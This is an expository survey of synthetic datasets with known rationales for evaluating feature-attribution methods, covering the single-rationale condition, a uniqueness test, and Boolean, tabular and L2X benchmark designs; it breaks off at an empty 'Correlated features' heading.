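# Synthetic datasets with a known rationale for testing feature-attribution methods

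## What these datasets test and the assumptions they rest on

A feature-attribution method scores how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to one output. The features may be pixels, words, table columns, time steps in a series or graph edges. To test such methods, researchers write a program that generates inputs and computes each label from features they choose. They then train a model on this synthetic dataset and compare the attribution scores with the features the program used. The function that computes the label is the label rule, and the set of features that accounts for a label or a prediction is its rationale. The comparison is fair only if every input has a single valid rationale and the trained model relies on it.

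### Attribution methods

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the attribution for a prediction f(x) on an input with D features as a vector e = (e₁, …, e_D), where e_j estimates the importance of feature j for that prediction. Attribution methods differ in how they compute these estimates.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output would change under a tiny change to each feature. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) point out in *Right for the Right Reasons* that the gradient can be small even for features that matter when the input is far from the decision boundary, where the model's confidence is high. Integrated gradients addresses this by accumulating gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one. Its scores add up to the difference in output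 between the two inputs.

Shapley-value methods, of which SHAP is the best known, come from game theory. They score a feature by the average effect of adding it on the output, over all the orders in which the features could be added. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs on them and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the scores. Occlusion covers one region of the input at a time with a uniform value and records how far the output falls.

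Class activation maps (CAMs) were made for convolutional image networks. A layer of such a network computes a stack of small grids of activations, A₁, A₂ and so on. The map is a weighted sum of these grids, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …, with weights that depend on the class. Negative values are then set to zero, and the result is stretched to the size of the image. In the deepest layers, the grid often has only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so these maps tend to look like blobs.

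Two feature-attribution methods can rank the features of the same prediction quite differently, so users need a way to tell which ranking to believe.

### Why real data have no answer key

A set of labelled photographs does not record which pixels a particular network used to predict each label, and the network may have used features that nobody expected. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a set of X-ray images in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, and the model learns to detect the cross. An attribution map that highlights the cross correctly shows what the model used, but a doctor who expected to see the tumour will call it a bad map. Outlining the object in each photograph does not solve the problem, because if a bird species appears only in front of trees, the network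 may identify the species by the trees.

Many evaluations compare attributions with regions that human annotators have marked as relevant. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, distinguishes plausibility, which is agreement with human expectations, from fidelity, which is agreement with the model's actual reasoning. Annotations measure plausibility, so an accurate attribution scores badly when the model relies on regions the annotators did not mark. A map that highlights the centre of every image can score well. A person looking at a strange heat map also cannot tell whether the method or the model has failed.

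Some tests don't need a known rationale, because they alter the input and measure how the output changes, but they have problems too. The widely used Average Drop score multiplies the image by the attribution map and measures how much confidence the model loses. A map that marks every pixel as fully important hides nothing and gets the best possible score. On 1,000 photographs, Domeniconi and colleagues also tested a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, and its Average Drop was comparable to that of genuine methods. Altered photographs can also be unlike anything in the training data, and models may behave unpredictably on them.

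If the program that generates a synthetic dataset fixes exactly one rationale for each label, as Dembinsky and colleagues put it, an attribution's agreement with that rationale can measure its fidelity. This conclusion depends on a chain of inferences, which a small example illustrates.

### The inference in four steps

Suppose a program draws images with a circle on the left and a square on the right, always in the same places on a grey background. It tosses one coin to colour the circle red or blue and another to colour the square. The label is 1 if the circle is red and 0 if it is blue. The circle is the planted feature, the one put there to determine the label, and the ground-truth mask marks its pixels as relevant and all others as irrelevant. The argument for scoring attributions against this mask runs as follows:

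1. The label rule is known, because the maker of the dataset wrote it.
2. The rule and the data leave one rationale per image, the colour of the circle.
3. The trained model predicts the labels accurately, so it uses that rationale.
4. A correct attribution for this model must therefore fall on the circle, and attribution elsewhere is an error.

A set of features is sufficient if its values determine the label whatever values the data allow the other features to take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. The single-rationale condition defines uniqueness by requiring every image to have exactly one minimal sufficient set, and a formal test for it exists. The example meets this condition if each whole shape counts as a feature, but not if each pixel does, because any one pixel of the circle reveals the colour and each image would therefore have as many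 rationales as the circle has pixels.

The inference from accuracy to reliance is partly sound. Recolouring the circle in any image and leaving the rest alone gives another image that the program could have drawn, with the opposite label. A model that is right on every possible image must therefore change its answer, which means it responds to the circle. But it may also respond to the square. For example, a model might give label 1 a probability of 0.99 when both shapes are red and 0.90 when the circle is red and the square is blue, and never make a mistake. A small attribution score on the square would be correct for that model, but it would count as an error when compared with the mask.

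#### When the data leave two rationales

If the program instead tosses a single coin and gives both shapes the same colour, the label rule still depends only on the circle, but the square now carries the same information in every image. The two colours are redundant cues, so a model that uses only the square will be perfectly accurate. A correct attribution for that model falls entirely on the square and scores zero against the mask, while a faulty method that happens to highlight circles gets a perfect score.

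An "or" in the label rule causes a related difficulty called overdetermination. If the label is 1 whenever at least one shape is red, then when an image has two red shapes, either one is enough to make the label 1, even if the coins are independent.

Ross and colleagues deliberately built redundant cues into their Toy Color dataset of 5 by 5 pixel images in four possible colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels all match and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In class 2, neither holds. A network could classify the images by either rule, but theirs consistently learned the corner rule, regardless of initialisation. When they penalised the network for sensitivity to the corners, it switched to the top row, and at intermediate settings it used a mixture of the two rules. For the network trained without the penalty, every faithful attribution would have failed against a mask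 covering only the top-row pixels and been marked incomplete against a mask covering both groups.

#### When the model does not use the rationale

A model can rely on something other than the rationale even when the dataset is built correctly. For example, if the square matches the circle in 95% of the images, the circle is still the only rationale, because the square indicates the wrong label in the other 5%. But a model that uses only the square will be 95% accurate. A researcher who takes that accuracy as proof that the model relies on the circle will score its attributions against the wrong shape.

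Dembinsky and colleagues repeat a common recommendation to evaluate only inputs that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. This does not help here. The square-reading model is correct exactly when the two colours agree, so the filter removes the images where they differ, which are the only ones that could show that the model relies on the square.

Ross and colleagues also made Decoy MNIST by adding a small grey swatch to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The swatch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy on the original images, but 99.6% and 55% with the swatches. Training accuracy alone would therefore have made the misled network look better. Both LIME and input gradients correctly highlighted the swatch, but scoring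 them against a mask of the digit's shape would have counted this as an error.

Shortcuts can also enter by accident. Baer (2026), whose *xaitimesynth* software package plants patterns in artificial time series, warns that the generating process may leave systematic differences between the classes outside the planted pattern. Rescaling can easily do this. Suppose one class has a pulse with an average height of 2 over 30 of its 100 time steps, and the program then shifts every series to a mean of zero. The pulse raises the mean by 0.6, so the shift lowers the other 70 steps by 0.6, and a model can recognise the class from the background alone.

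Domeniconi and colleagues try to close such gaps. They paste one of six kinds of geometric shape onto crowded picture-book scenes, draw the scenes for all six classes from the same distribution, and use different scenes for training and testing. Their networks reach about 99% test accuracy. A network that used only the background could do no better than chance, so this accuracy is good evidence that the shapes drive the predictions. It is weaker evidence about which pixels of a shape matter, because the mask marks the whole shape and a network may be able to tell a square from a circle by a corner.

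### Data-side and model-side ground truth

In each of these failures, the dataset's maker knows which features determine the label but not which features determine the model's output. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti distinguish these as two notions of ground truth. Data-side ground truth is the set of features that fix the label under the label rule, and model-side ground truth is the set of features that drive the tested model. An attribution method describes a model, so it should be judged against the model-side ground truth, even where the model relies on something undesirable. The mask records the data-side ground truth, so scores against it measure fidelity only where the two coincide.

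Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti fault several synthetic tests for tabular data because they define the correct explanation independently of the model. Baer reports a similar criticism by Rawal and colleagues, that synthetic evaluation does not reflect the decision boundary the model has learned. Baer defends the approach because it gives researchers full control over at least the data.

Researchers can test directly whether a model uses one part S_j of the input by intervening on it. They change S_j, keep the rest, and take the difference in output, f(x) − f(x \ S_j), where x \ S_j is the altered input. For a model that uses the circle, recolouring it from red to blue might lower the probability of label 1 from 0.99 to 0.01, a difference of 0.98, while recolouring the square changes nothing. A model that uses the square gives the opposite result. The altered image is still an ordinary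 member of the dataset, as long as the program colours the shapes independently, whereas the same operation on a photograph would leave a hole or a patch of invented pixels.

### Origins and present state

Researchers were testing importance scores on artificial functions before most of the methods now under test existed. In *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis* (2011), Cortez and Embrechts generated three inputs and set the output of one function to y = 0.7 sin(πx₁/2N) + 0.3 sin(πx₂/2N), with N = 1,000, so the first input has about 70% of the influence, the second has the rest and the third has none. They first confirmed that their neural networks predicted the output well, then checked whether each measure of importance recovered that order. The existing method, which varies one input at a time, recovered it reliably only when the output was a continuous number.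 Their own method failed in only four cases. Their later paper, *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining models* (2013), extended the tests to ten synthetic datasets and four types of model.

The 2011 functions gave one ranking of the inputs for a whole dataset. Ross and colleagues studied explanations of single predictions, mainly to train models that avoid misleading features. They used Toy Color and Decoy MNIST for this purpose, and later reviewers have counted both as benchmarks for attribution methods.

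Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 works, compares explanations with a ground-truth dataset; 69 of these works use human annotations and 50 use synthetic data. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the single-rationale condition as an ideal that is not always met in practice, and give five examples in a footnote: Faber and colleagues (2021), Tritscher and colleagues (2020), Yang and Kim (2019), Arras and colleagues (2019), and Kim and colleagues (2018). These examples don't come from an audit, so some of the other 45 synthetic-data works may also fail to meet the condition. They also call it the "central assumption" of the whole approach that accurate predictions imply the intended rationale.

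Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, examined sixteen image benchmarks, which together had tested 32 explanation methods. The benchmarks rank different methods first. The reviewers attribute this to differences in models and datasets, and some methods may well suit some settings. Masks that do not match what the models use would also produce different rankings. Certain methods never come first, and the reviewers suggest that these may be unreliable. The evidence is weak for many of them, since 13 of the 32 methods appear in only one benchmark.

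## Stating the rationale and checking that it is the only one

The maker of a dataset has to work out the rationale separately for each input, rather than simply list every feature in the label rule, because for many inputs only some of those features are needed to determine the label. Suppose the label is 1 only when two switches are both on. If the first switch is off, the label is 0 whether or not the second is on, so the first switch alone accounts for the label. The rationale also depends on which inputs the program can generate.

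Let D be the set of all inputs that the program can generate, and let y(x) be the label of input x. A set S of features is sufficient for x if every input in D with the same values as x on S also has the label y(x). A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. When the label rule is deterministic, the set of all features is sufficient because only x matches x on every feature, so every input has at least one minimal sufficient set. If the program also flips some labels at random, no set of features determines the label, so these definitions apply to the labels before the flips.

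### The same idea in logic

Logicians call a combination of feature values an implicant of a Boolean function if it forces the function to be 1. An implicant is prime if removing any of its values would leave the function free to be 0. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses prime implicants to explain classifiers' decisions and calls them abductive explanations. According to *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021), they are also called "PI-explanations" and "sufficient reasons". That paper describes the idea as invariance under intervention, meaning that as long as the features in the explanation keep their values, changing the others does not alter the class.

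These works apply the definition to a trained classifier. Applying it to the label rule instead gives the data-side rationale. However, the standard version considers every change to the other features, including those that produce inputs the program never generates. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, avoided this by leaving the function undefined on impossible inputs, so that an implicant only has to hold for inputs that can occur. This is the definition of sufficiency over D given above.

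Their running example shows how the rationale depends on D. The label is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are equal. If all four combinations can occur, the rationale of (0, 0) is both features. Now suppose that (1, 0) cannot occur. At (0, 0), x₂ = 0 is then enough to determine the label, because no other possible input has x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), x₁ = 1 is enough for the same reason. The label rule has not changed, but a ground-truth mask that marks both features would now be wrong for these two inputs.

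A decision can have several explanations. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) keeps only those that apply to the most possible inputs, which greatly reduces their number but can still leave more than one. This filter makes sense for giving a person a short, general explanation, but it does not help in testing attribution methods, because a model can use a rationale that the filter discards.

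### A test for uniqueness

Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, so listing every minimal sufficient set of every input is laborious. A shorter test only needs the features that matter on their own. Let N(x) be the set of features i for which D contains an input that differs from x in i alone and has a different label. In the analysis of Boolean functions, these features are called pivotal for x. The input x has exactly one minimal sufficient set if and only if N(x) is itself sufficient. The proof has three steps:

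1. Every sufficient set contains N(x). If a set S omits a feature i in N(x), then D contains an input that agrees with x on all of S but has another label, so S is not sufficient.
2. If N(x) is sufficient, it is the only minimal sufficient set. Any other sufficient set contains N(x) plus features that it could drop.
3. If x has only one minimal sufficient set M, then M equals N(x). Take any feature i in M and consider the set of all features except i. If this set were sufficient, removing unneeded features would yield a minimal sufficient set without i, contradicting the uniqueness of M. So it is not sufficient, which means that D contains an input that differs from x only in i and has another label. Every feature of M is therefore in N(x), and by step 1 every feature of N(x) is in M.

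The argument does not require the features to be binary or independent. When an input passes, the test also supplies its mask, N(x).

This is easy to compute for a small table. For each row, we change one feature at a time, keep the changes that give a possible input, and note which alter the label. We then collect all possible inputs that share the row's values on N(x) and check that they have the same label.

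The check has to cover every row the program could generate, not just the rows it did generate. In a random sample of 100 of the 4,096 possible rows of twelve Boolean columns, about three rows in four have no neighbour that differs in a single column. N(x) is then empty for those rows, and the rule fails the test even if it would pass if every possible row were included. If D is too large to enumerate, a researcher can hold N(x) fixed and redraw the other features at random. If any label changes, N(x) is not sufficient, but finding no change is only weak evidence that it is. For an AND of twelve features, N(x) is empty at the all-zero input, so all twelve features are redrawn. Only one input in 4,096 has the label 1, and a thousand random draws would miss it about 78% of the time. Deriving sufficiency from the label rule itself is safer.

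### AND, OR and XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives the label 1 when exactly one of two Boolean inputs is 1. If all four input combinations are possible, the only minimal sufficient set contains both inputs, because neither determines the label alone.

| (x₁, x₂) | XOR | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |
| (0, 1) | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} | {x₂} |
| (1, 0) | {x₁, x₂} | {x₂} | {x₁} |
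| (1, 1) | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} |

XOR always passes, because changing either bit changes the label, so N(x) contains both bits. AND fails at (0, 0). Changing one bit there leaves the label at 0, so N(x) is empty, and the empty set is not sufficient because the label is not the same for all inputs. Either 0 alone is enough to determine the label, so the label is overdetermined. OR fails at (1, 1) because either 1 alone is enough to determine the label.

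The share of rows that pass falls quickly as a conjunction gets longer. In an AND of n inputs, the all-ones row passes, with all n features as its rationale. A row with exactly one zero also passes, with that zero as its rationale. Every row with two or more zeros fails, because each zero is a rationale by itself. So n + 1 of the 2ⁿ rows pass, which is 3 of 4 for n = 2 but only 13 of 4,096 for n = 12.

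A rule can contain XOR and still fail the check for a single rationale. In (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄), all four features form the only rationale when both XORs are 1. When just one XOR is 0, its two features form the only rationale. When both are 0, which happens in a quarter of the rows, {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄} are each enough to determine the output, so the row has two rationales.

In all these examples, the rows that fail are those where no single change alters the label. Rows tend to fail well inside a class and pass next to the boundary between classes.

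A researcher can leave the failing rows out of the scoring but should keep them in the training data, because deleting them changes D and can give a passing row a second rationale. Consider the rule (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃. Two of its eight rows fail, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The row (0, 0, 1) passes, with x₃ as its rationale. If the researcher deletes the two failing rows, (0, 0, 1) is the only row left where x₁ and x₂ are both 0. Those two zeros now identify the row, so {x₁, x₂} is a second rationale, and a model trained on the reduced table could use it.

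### Features that depend on each other

Suppose a table's label is x₁, and the column x₂ is a copy of x₁. The only possible rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1). No possible input differs from either row in exactly one column, so N(x) is empty for both, and both fail the check. Either column alone determines the label, so the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁} and {x₂}. The images in which one coin toss coloured both the circle and the square fail for the same reason.

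More generally, if the other features always determine a feature's value, that feature can never belong to N(x), because it cannot change alone. This affects a common way of encoding categories, in which a month becomes twelve Boolean columns with a 1 in exactly one of them. If the label is 1 for January, a March row has two rationales: the 1 in the March column and the 0 in the January column. Treating the twelve columns as one feature with twelve values solves the problem. The pixels of the coloured circle should also be treated as one feature, because the program never recolours them one at a time.

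If two reasons hold for exactly the same possible inputs, Gorji and Rubin treat them as equivalent and pick one arbitrarily. Under this rule, a row with a copied column has one reason. But for attribution scores, the two columns have to count separately, because a model may use either and a correct attribution will mark the one it uses.

Dependence between features can also remove a rationale. Gorji and Rubin describe a classifier that shortlists graduates according to whether they took courses in logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence (AI). The university's enrolment rules allow five of the combinations that the classifier accepts. Three of these five have two sufficient reasons if the rules are ignored, but only one does if they are taken into account. That one is the student who took every course except logic, for whom one reason is having taken knowledge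 representation and the other is having taken AI but not logic. A dataset's maker therefore has to run the test on the data as generated, because the formula for the label does not by itself determine how many sufficient reasons an example has.

The test depends on which inputs can occur, not on how often they occur. So if the square matches the circle in 95% of the images, all the images still pass, although a model could rely on the square.

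### The Würzburg Boolean datasets

In *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data*, Tritscher, Ring, Schlör and colleagues (2020) used Boolean label rules to test whether attribution methods developed mainly on images also worked on tables. Each of their datasets has twelve Boolean features and contains all 4,096 possible rows exactly once, according to the University of Würzburg Data Science Chair's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*. The label depends only on the first few columns, and an extra column lists the relevant features of each row.

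They adapted their definition of a relevant feature from the analysis of Boolean functions, where a feature's influence is the share of inputs at which changing it alone changes the output. According to *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025), the adapted definition counts a feature as relevant if it is decisive for the value of its parent node, the operation it feeds into. In "true AND false", the "false" is relevant because changing it changes the result.

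For each formula, Tritscher and colleagues trained a neural network to 100% accuracy. Because the table contains every possible input, the network's decisions match the label rule everywhere, which high accuracy does not usually guarantee. Any set of features sufficient for the label is therefore also sufficient for the network's decision. The network's confidence may still vary within a class and depend on irrelevant columns. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from the University of Würzburg Data Science Chair, explains that the design was meant to avoid blaming an attribution method for the network's errors.

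They evaluated eight methods. The original method papers they cite cover gradient maps, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP, Shapley values estimated by sampling, and several techniques that pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, such as layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. For a row with k relevant features, an attribution counted as correct only if its k highest-scoring features were exactly those.

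Many of the methods failed on a plain XOR. Most were perfect on simple formulas without XOR, but their performance fell quickly and consistently as these formulas grew. The University of Würzburg Data Science Chair concluded that the results cast doubt on using the methods for complex real-world tasks.

#### Which rows have one rationale

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues say that these data have a known and unique set of relevant features for each row, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues list the study among those that do not always meet the single-rationale condition. Both can be true, because a definition of relevance can return one set of features for a row that has two rationales. For "true OR true", changing only one input does not change the result, so the definition counts neither input as relevant, even though either is enough to make the result true. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue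 instead that both inputs matter, and they replace yes-or-no relevance with a graded degree of responsibility.

In a nested formula, a feature can also be decisive for its parent node without belonging to N(x). At (0, 0, 0, 0), each feature of (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄) is decisive for its own XOR, but changing any one feature leaves the label the same. Read literally, the definition marks all four features and so merges two separate rationales into one mask.

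The number of rows that pass depends on how many columns the formula uses. The published XOR rule is f1 XOR f2, so all 4,096 rows pass. The dataset page does not give the number of columns for the other rules. An AND of the first two columns would pass on 3,072 rows, while an AND of all twelve would pass on only 13.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues reproduced the experiment, also with twelve-input networks. They used AND, OR, XOR, the double XOR above, and two families of nested formulas with three to ten variables. One family alternates AND with OR, as in ((x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃) AND x₄, and the other alternates XOR with AND. The passing rows of a nested formula can be counted by adding one variable at a time. Joining a new variable with XOR adds it to every rationale and leaves the share of passing rows unchanged. Joining it with AND makes a row fail when the new variable and the formula so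 far are both 0. If only the new variable is 0, it is the sole rationale, so the row passes. If the new variable is 1, the row passes if it passed before. OR works the same way with 0 and 1 exchanged. Columns the formula does not use do not affect the shares.

| Label rule | Variables used | Rows with one rationale |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| AND, or OR | 2 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| AND, or OR | 12 | 13 of 4,096 (0.3%) |
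| (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄) | 4 | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| AND alternating with OR | 3 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| AND alternating with OR | 10 | 683 of 1,024 (67%) |
| XOR alternating with AND | 3 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| XOR alternating with AND | 10 | 544 of 1,024 (53%) |

The XOR results are the easiest to interpret because a method cannot be marked wrong there for finding a second valid rationale. In the replication, DeepLIFT found exactly the right features in 83% of cases, sampled Shapley values in 69%, gradient maps in 68% and KernelSHAP in 2%. B-ReX, the replicators' own method, was always right. On AND, KernelSHAP was right in 7% of cases and sampled Shapley values in 88%. These two methods estimate the same kind of score, so the gap between them probably comes from poor estimates at the software library's default settings, not from Shapley values themselves.

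Longer nested formulas are more difficult and have a larger share of ambiguous rows. From three to ten variables, the accuracy of sampled Shapley values fell from 70% to 49% on formulas of AND and OR, and unevenly from 40% to 15% on those with XOR. The extra ambiguous rows can account for only part of this decline. If every ambiguous row counted as an error and accuracy on the others stayed constant, accuracy at ten variables would be about 63% without XOR and 29% with it. The rest of the decline may occur because longer rationales are harder to match exactly.

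### One rationale, many correct scores

Even when the rationale is unique, it does not determine how much of the score each of its features should receive. At (1, 1), an AND has the single rationale {x₁, x₂}. Suppose a model computes the AND as max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2). This gives 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three inputs, so the model is perfect. Common definitions of attribution give it these scores at (1, 1):

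| Definition | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, replacing the feature with 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, relative to (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, relative to data where x₁ is 1 in 90% of rows and x₂ in 50% | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from (0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In the third row, the features are independent and the scores depend on how surprising each value is. Before either feature is known, the expected output is 0.45. Learning that x₁ is 1 raises it by 0.05, or by 0.1 if x₂ is already known, for an average of 0.075. Learning that x₂ is 1 raises it by 0.45, or by 0.5 if x₁ is already known. The gradient methods instead give x₁ the higher score because it has a larger coefficient in the model's formula, even though the larger coefficient doesn't change the output for any of the four possible inputs.

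Each of the five pairs of scores is correct under its own definition and positive for both features. A mask can reveal attribution outside {x₁, x₂}, but it is no basis for preferring equal scores to unequal ones.

A correct score can be zero even for a feature in the rationale. For XOR at (1, 1), both features have a Shapley value of zero relative to (0, 0), because each raises the output from 0 to 1 when added first and lowers it from 1 to 0 when added second, and these effects average to zero. Relative to data in which all four inputs are equally common, both features get −0.25. The choice of reference point, rather than an error in the calculation, could explain some of the failures on XOR that Tritscher and colleagues reported.

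## Generating tables and time series from a known label rule

A table of Boolean features can contain every possible row, but a table of real numbers cannot. Its maker has to draw a sample of rows and derive their rationales from the label rule. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the distribution of the features, including any correlation between them.
2. Choose the label rule and the features it uses.
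3. Add irrelevant features, which a correct attribution should leave near zero if the model ignores them.
4. Decide whether to add noise, and whether to add it to the features or the labels.
5. Record the rationale of each row.

Cortez and Embrechts followed the first four steps with their weighted sine function. They drew 1,000 values for each of three inputs from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 125. Their rule, y = 0.7 sin(πx₁/2000) + 0.3 sin(πx₂/2000), does not use the third input and has no noise. For a classification version, they split y into three classes at 0.65 and 0.75.

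### Distributions and rules

The rationale depends on the range of the features as well as on the rule. Suppose the label is 1 when 2x₁ + x₂ is above zero. If both features are independent Gaussians, which have no upper or lower limit, a large enough change to either one can reverse the label. N(x), the set of features that can change the label on their own, therefore contains both features in every row, so all rows pass the uniqueness test with the same mask. If both features instead lie between −1 and 1, x₁ = 0.8 makes the sum positive whatever x₂ is, so the rationale is x₁ alone. When the features are drawn uniformly from this range, x₁ is the whole rationale in half of the rows.

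*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library that turns these choices into parameters. In most of its Gaussian experiments, every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of features has the same correlation ρ. The linear rule gives the d features the weights 0, 1, …, d − 1, so the first feature is irrelevant. A piecewise linear rule uses these weights when the features add up to more than zero and reverses their order otherwise. Under that rule, even a feature with weight zero matters, because it contributes to the sum that determines which weights apply. Because the feature distribution is known, the library can also compute reference Shapley values for the trained model on each row.

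To make the features more realistic, Liu and colleagues drew Gaussian features with the same correlations as 11 measurements in a real wine dataset. They labelled the artificial wines with a nearest-neighbour model fitted to the real ones. Anyone can run this label rule, but there is no formula that shows each row's rationale.

Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, used copulas, which separate the distribution of each column from the dependence between columns. With a Gaussian copula, the program draws correlated Gaussian values, converts each to its percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile of the distribution chosen for the column. The dataset's creator writes the label rule as a symbolic expression. A sigmoid function maps its value to between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the result into a class.

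Their tables can contain informative features, which the rule uses; nuisance features, which are random numbers between −1 and 1; and redundant features, which are random linear combinations of the informative ones. Redundant features break the single-rationale condition, as copied columns do. With two informative and two redundant columns, any two of the four generally determine the label.

When Barr and colleagues added two redundant and two nuisance columns to a table, the SHAP scores changed considerably. Even the sum of the scores over all columns did not match the original table's scores. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because the new network may have used the redundant columns.

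### Random labels and the L2X tasks

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced four tasks that later researchers have reused. They built them to test L2X, an attribution method that trains one neural network to select k features in each row and another to predict the model's output from the selected features. The first three tasks have ten independent Gaussian features. The program computes a number g(x) and then draws the label at random. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) writes the probability of label 1 as 1/(1 + g(x)), with these choices of g:

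- XOR: exp(x₁x₂)
- Orange skin: exp(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4)
- Nonlinear additive: exp(−100 sin(2x₁) + 2|x₂| + x₃ + exp(−x₄))

Random labels make accuracy harder to interpret. In the XOR task, x₁x₂ is often close to zero, so the label is often nearly a coin toss. Even a model that computes the exact probabilities would predict only about 63% of the labels correctly. Chen and colleagues assumed from the error rate that their networks had captured the important features and ignored the others. Comparing a network's output with the known probability for each row would be a stronger check.

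The dataset's maker also has to decide whether the rationale explains the probability or the more likely class. Changing any of the four orange-skin features changes the probability, so all four belong to the probability's rationale in every row. The more likely class depends only on whether the squares of the features add up to more than 4. A row with x₁ = x₂ = 3 therefore has two rationales for the class, x₁ alone and x₂ alone, because each square is 9, which already exceeds 4.

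In the nonlinear additive task, the label depends mostly on x₁. The sine term ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three terms add up to about 3 on average. In about 99% of rows, the sign of sin(2x₁) alone determines the more likely class. Chen and colleagues nevertheless count all four features as true ones, so a method can score lower for correctly assigning very little importance to x₂, x₃ and x₄.

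### Global and local importance

Global importance is one ranking of the features for a whole dataset, while local importance describes a single row, and the two can differ. In the weighted sine function, a row might have x₁ at its average of 500 and x₂ at 750, two standard deviations above average. Compared with a row where both are average, x₁ contributes nothing and x₂ adds 0.065. An attribution that ranks x₂ first is correct for this row, even though x₁ has about 70% of the influence overall.

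The global shares also depend on the measure. On the continuous version of this function, Cortez and Embrechts obtained shares of 70% and 30% with both the range and the gradient of the network's output, but 90% and 10% with its variance. Variance squares the effects, which increases the larger one's share.

A rule made of separate terms can also supply local ground truth, because each term has a value in each row. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) use these values as the reference in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*. They object to using gradients instead, because a gradient can have the opposite sign to the contribution. For the term x² at x = −1, the contribution is 1 and the gradient is −2. If a term contains several features, as x₄/x₁ does, its value does not show how much each feature contributes. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group terms that share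 features and compare only the group totals. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who reuse the sine function, obtain local ground truth by intervening on the trained model.

In the fourth L2X task, the set of relevant features changes from row to row. A switch feature, x₁, is drawn from one of two Gaussians, centred on 3 and −3. If it comes from the one centred on 3, features 2 to 5 determine the label by the orange-skin rule. Otherwise, features 6 to 9 determine it by the nonlinear additive rule. (Chen and colleagues later swap the two groups, but *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* supports this version.) The recorded rationale is the switch and the active group. The Gaussians overlap slightly, so the sign of x₁ indicates the wrong group in about one row in 740. Choosing the group by the sign of x₁ would avoid this.

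A switch can also create a second rationale when both branches give the same label. Suppose the label equals a if s = 1 and b if s = 0. In the row s = a = b = 1, the set {s, a} determines the label, but so does {a, b}, because the label is 1 whichever branch applies. Half of the eight possible rows have this problem. The L2X task has it too if the rationale explains the class. Giving each branch its own labels, such as classes 1 and 2 for the first branch and 3 and 4 for the second, leaves one rationale per row.

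Chen and colleagues scored each row by the median rank of its true features, and L2X did best on the switch task. They set k to the number of true features, which a user would not know for real data. A method can also get the best possible median while missing a true feature. With five true features, that median is 3, which a method achieves by ranking any three of them first, even if it ranks the switch last.

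*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) counted selections of the switch separately on three datasets with this structure. L2X found about 80% of the true features but selected the switch in only 24%, 31% and 62% of cases. One likely reason is that the first network receives the switch as input and can select features from the matching group, so the selection alone indicates to the second network which rule applies.

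The designs differ in how much ground truth they provide:

| Design | For the whole dataset | For each row |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sine function | Influence of about 70%, 30% and 0% | Value of each term, though its makers did not use it |
| First three L2X tasks | The features in the rule | The same features in every row |
| L2X switch task | The switch and two groups | The switch and the active group |
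| XAI-Bench | The label rule | Shapley values of the trained model |
| Copula-based tables | The coefficients of the rule | Available in some cases, for models trained only on informative features |
| xaitimesynth | The pattern for each class | The time window containing the pattern |

### Correlated features

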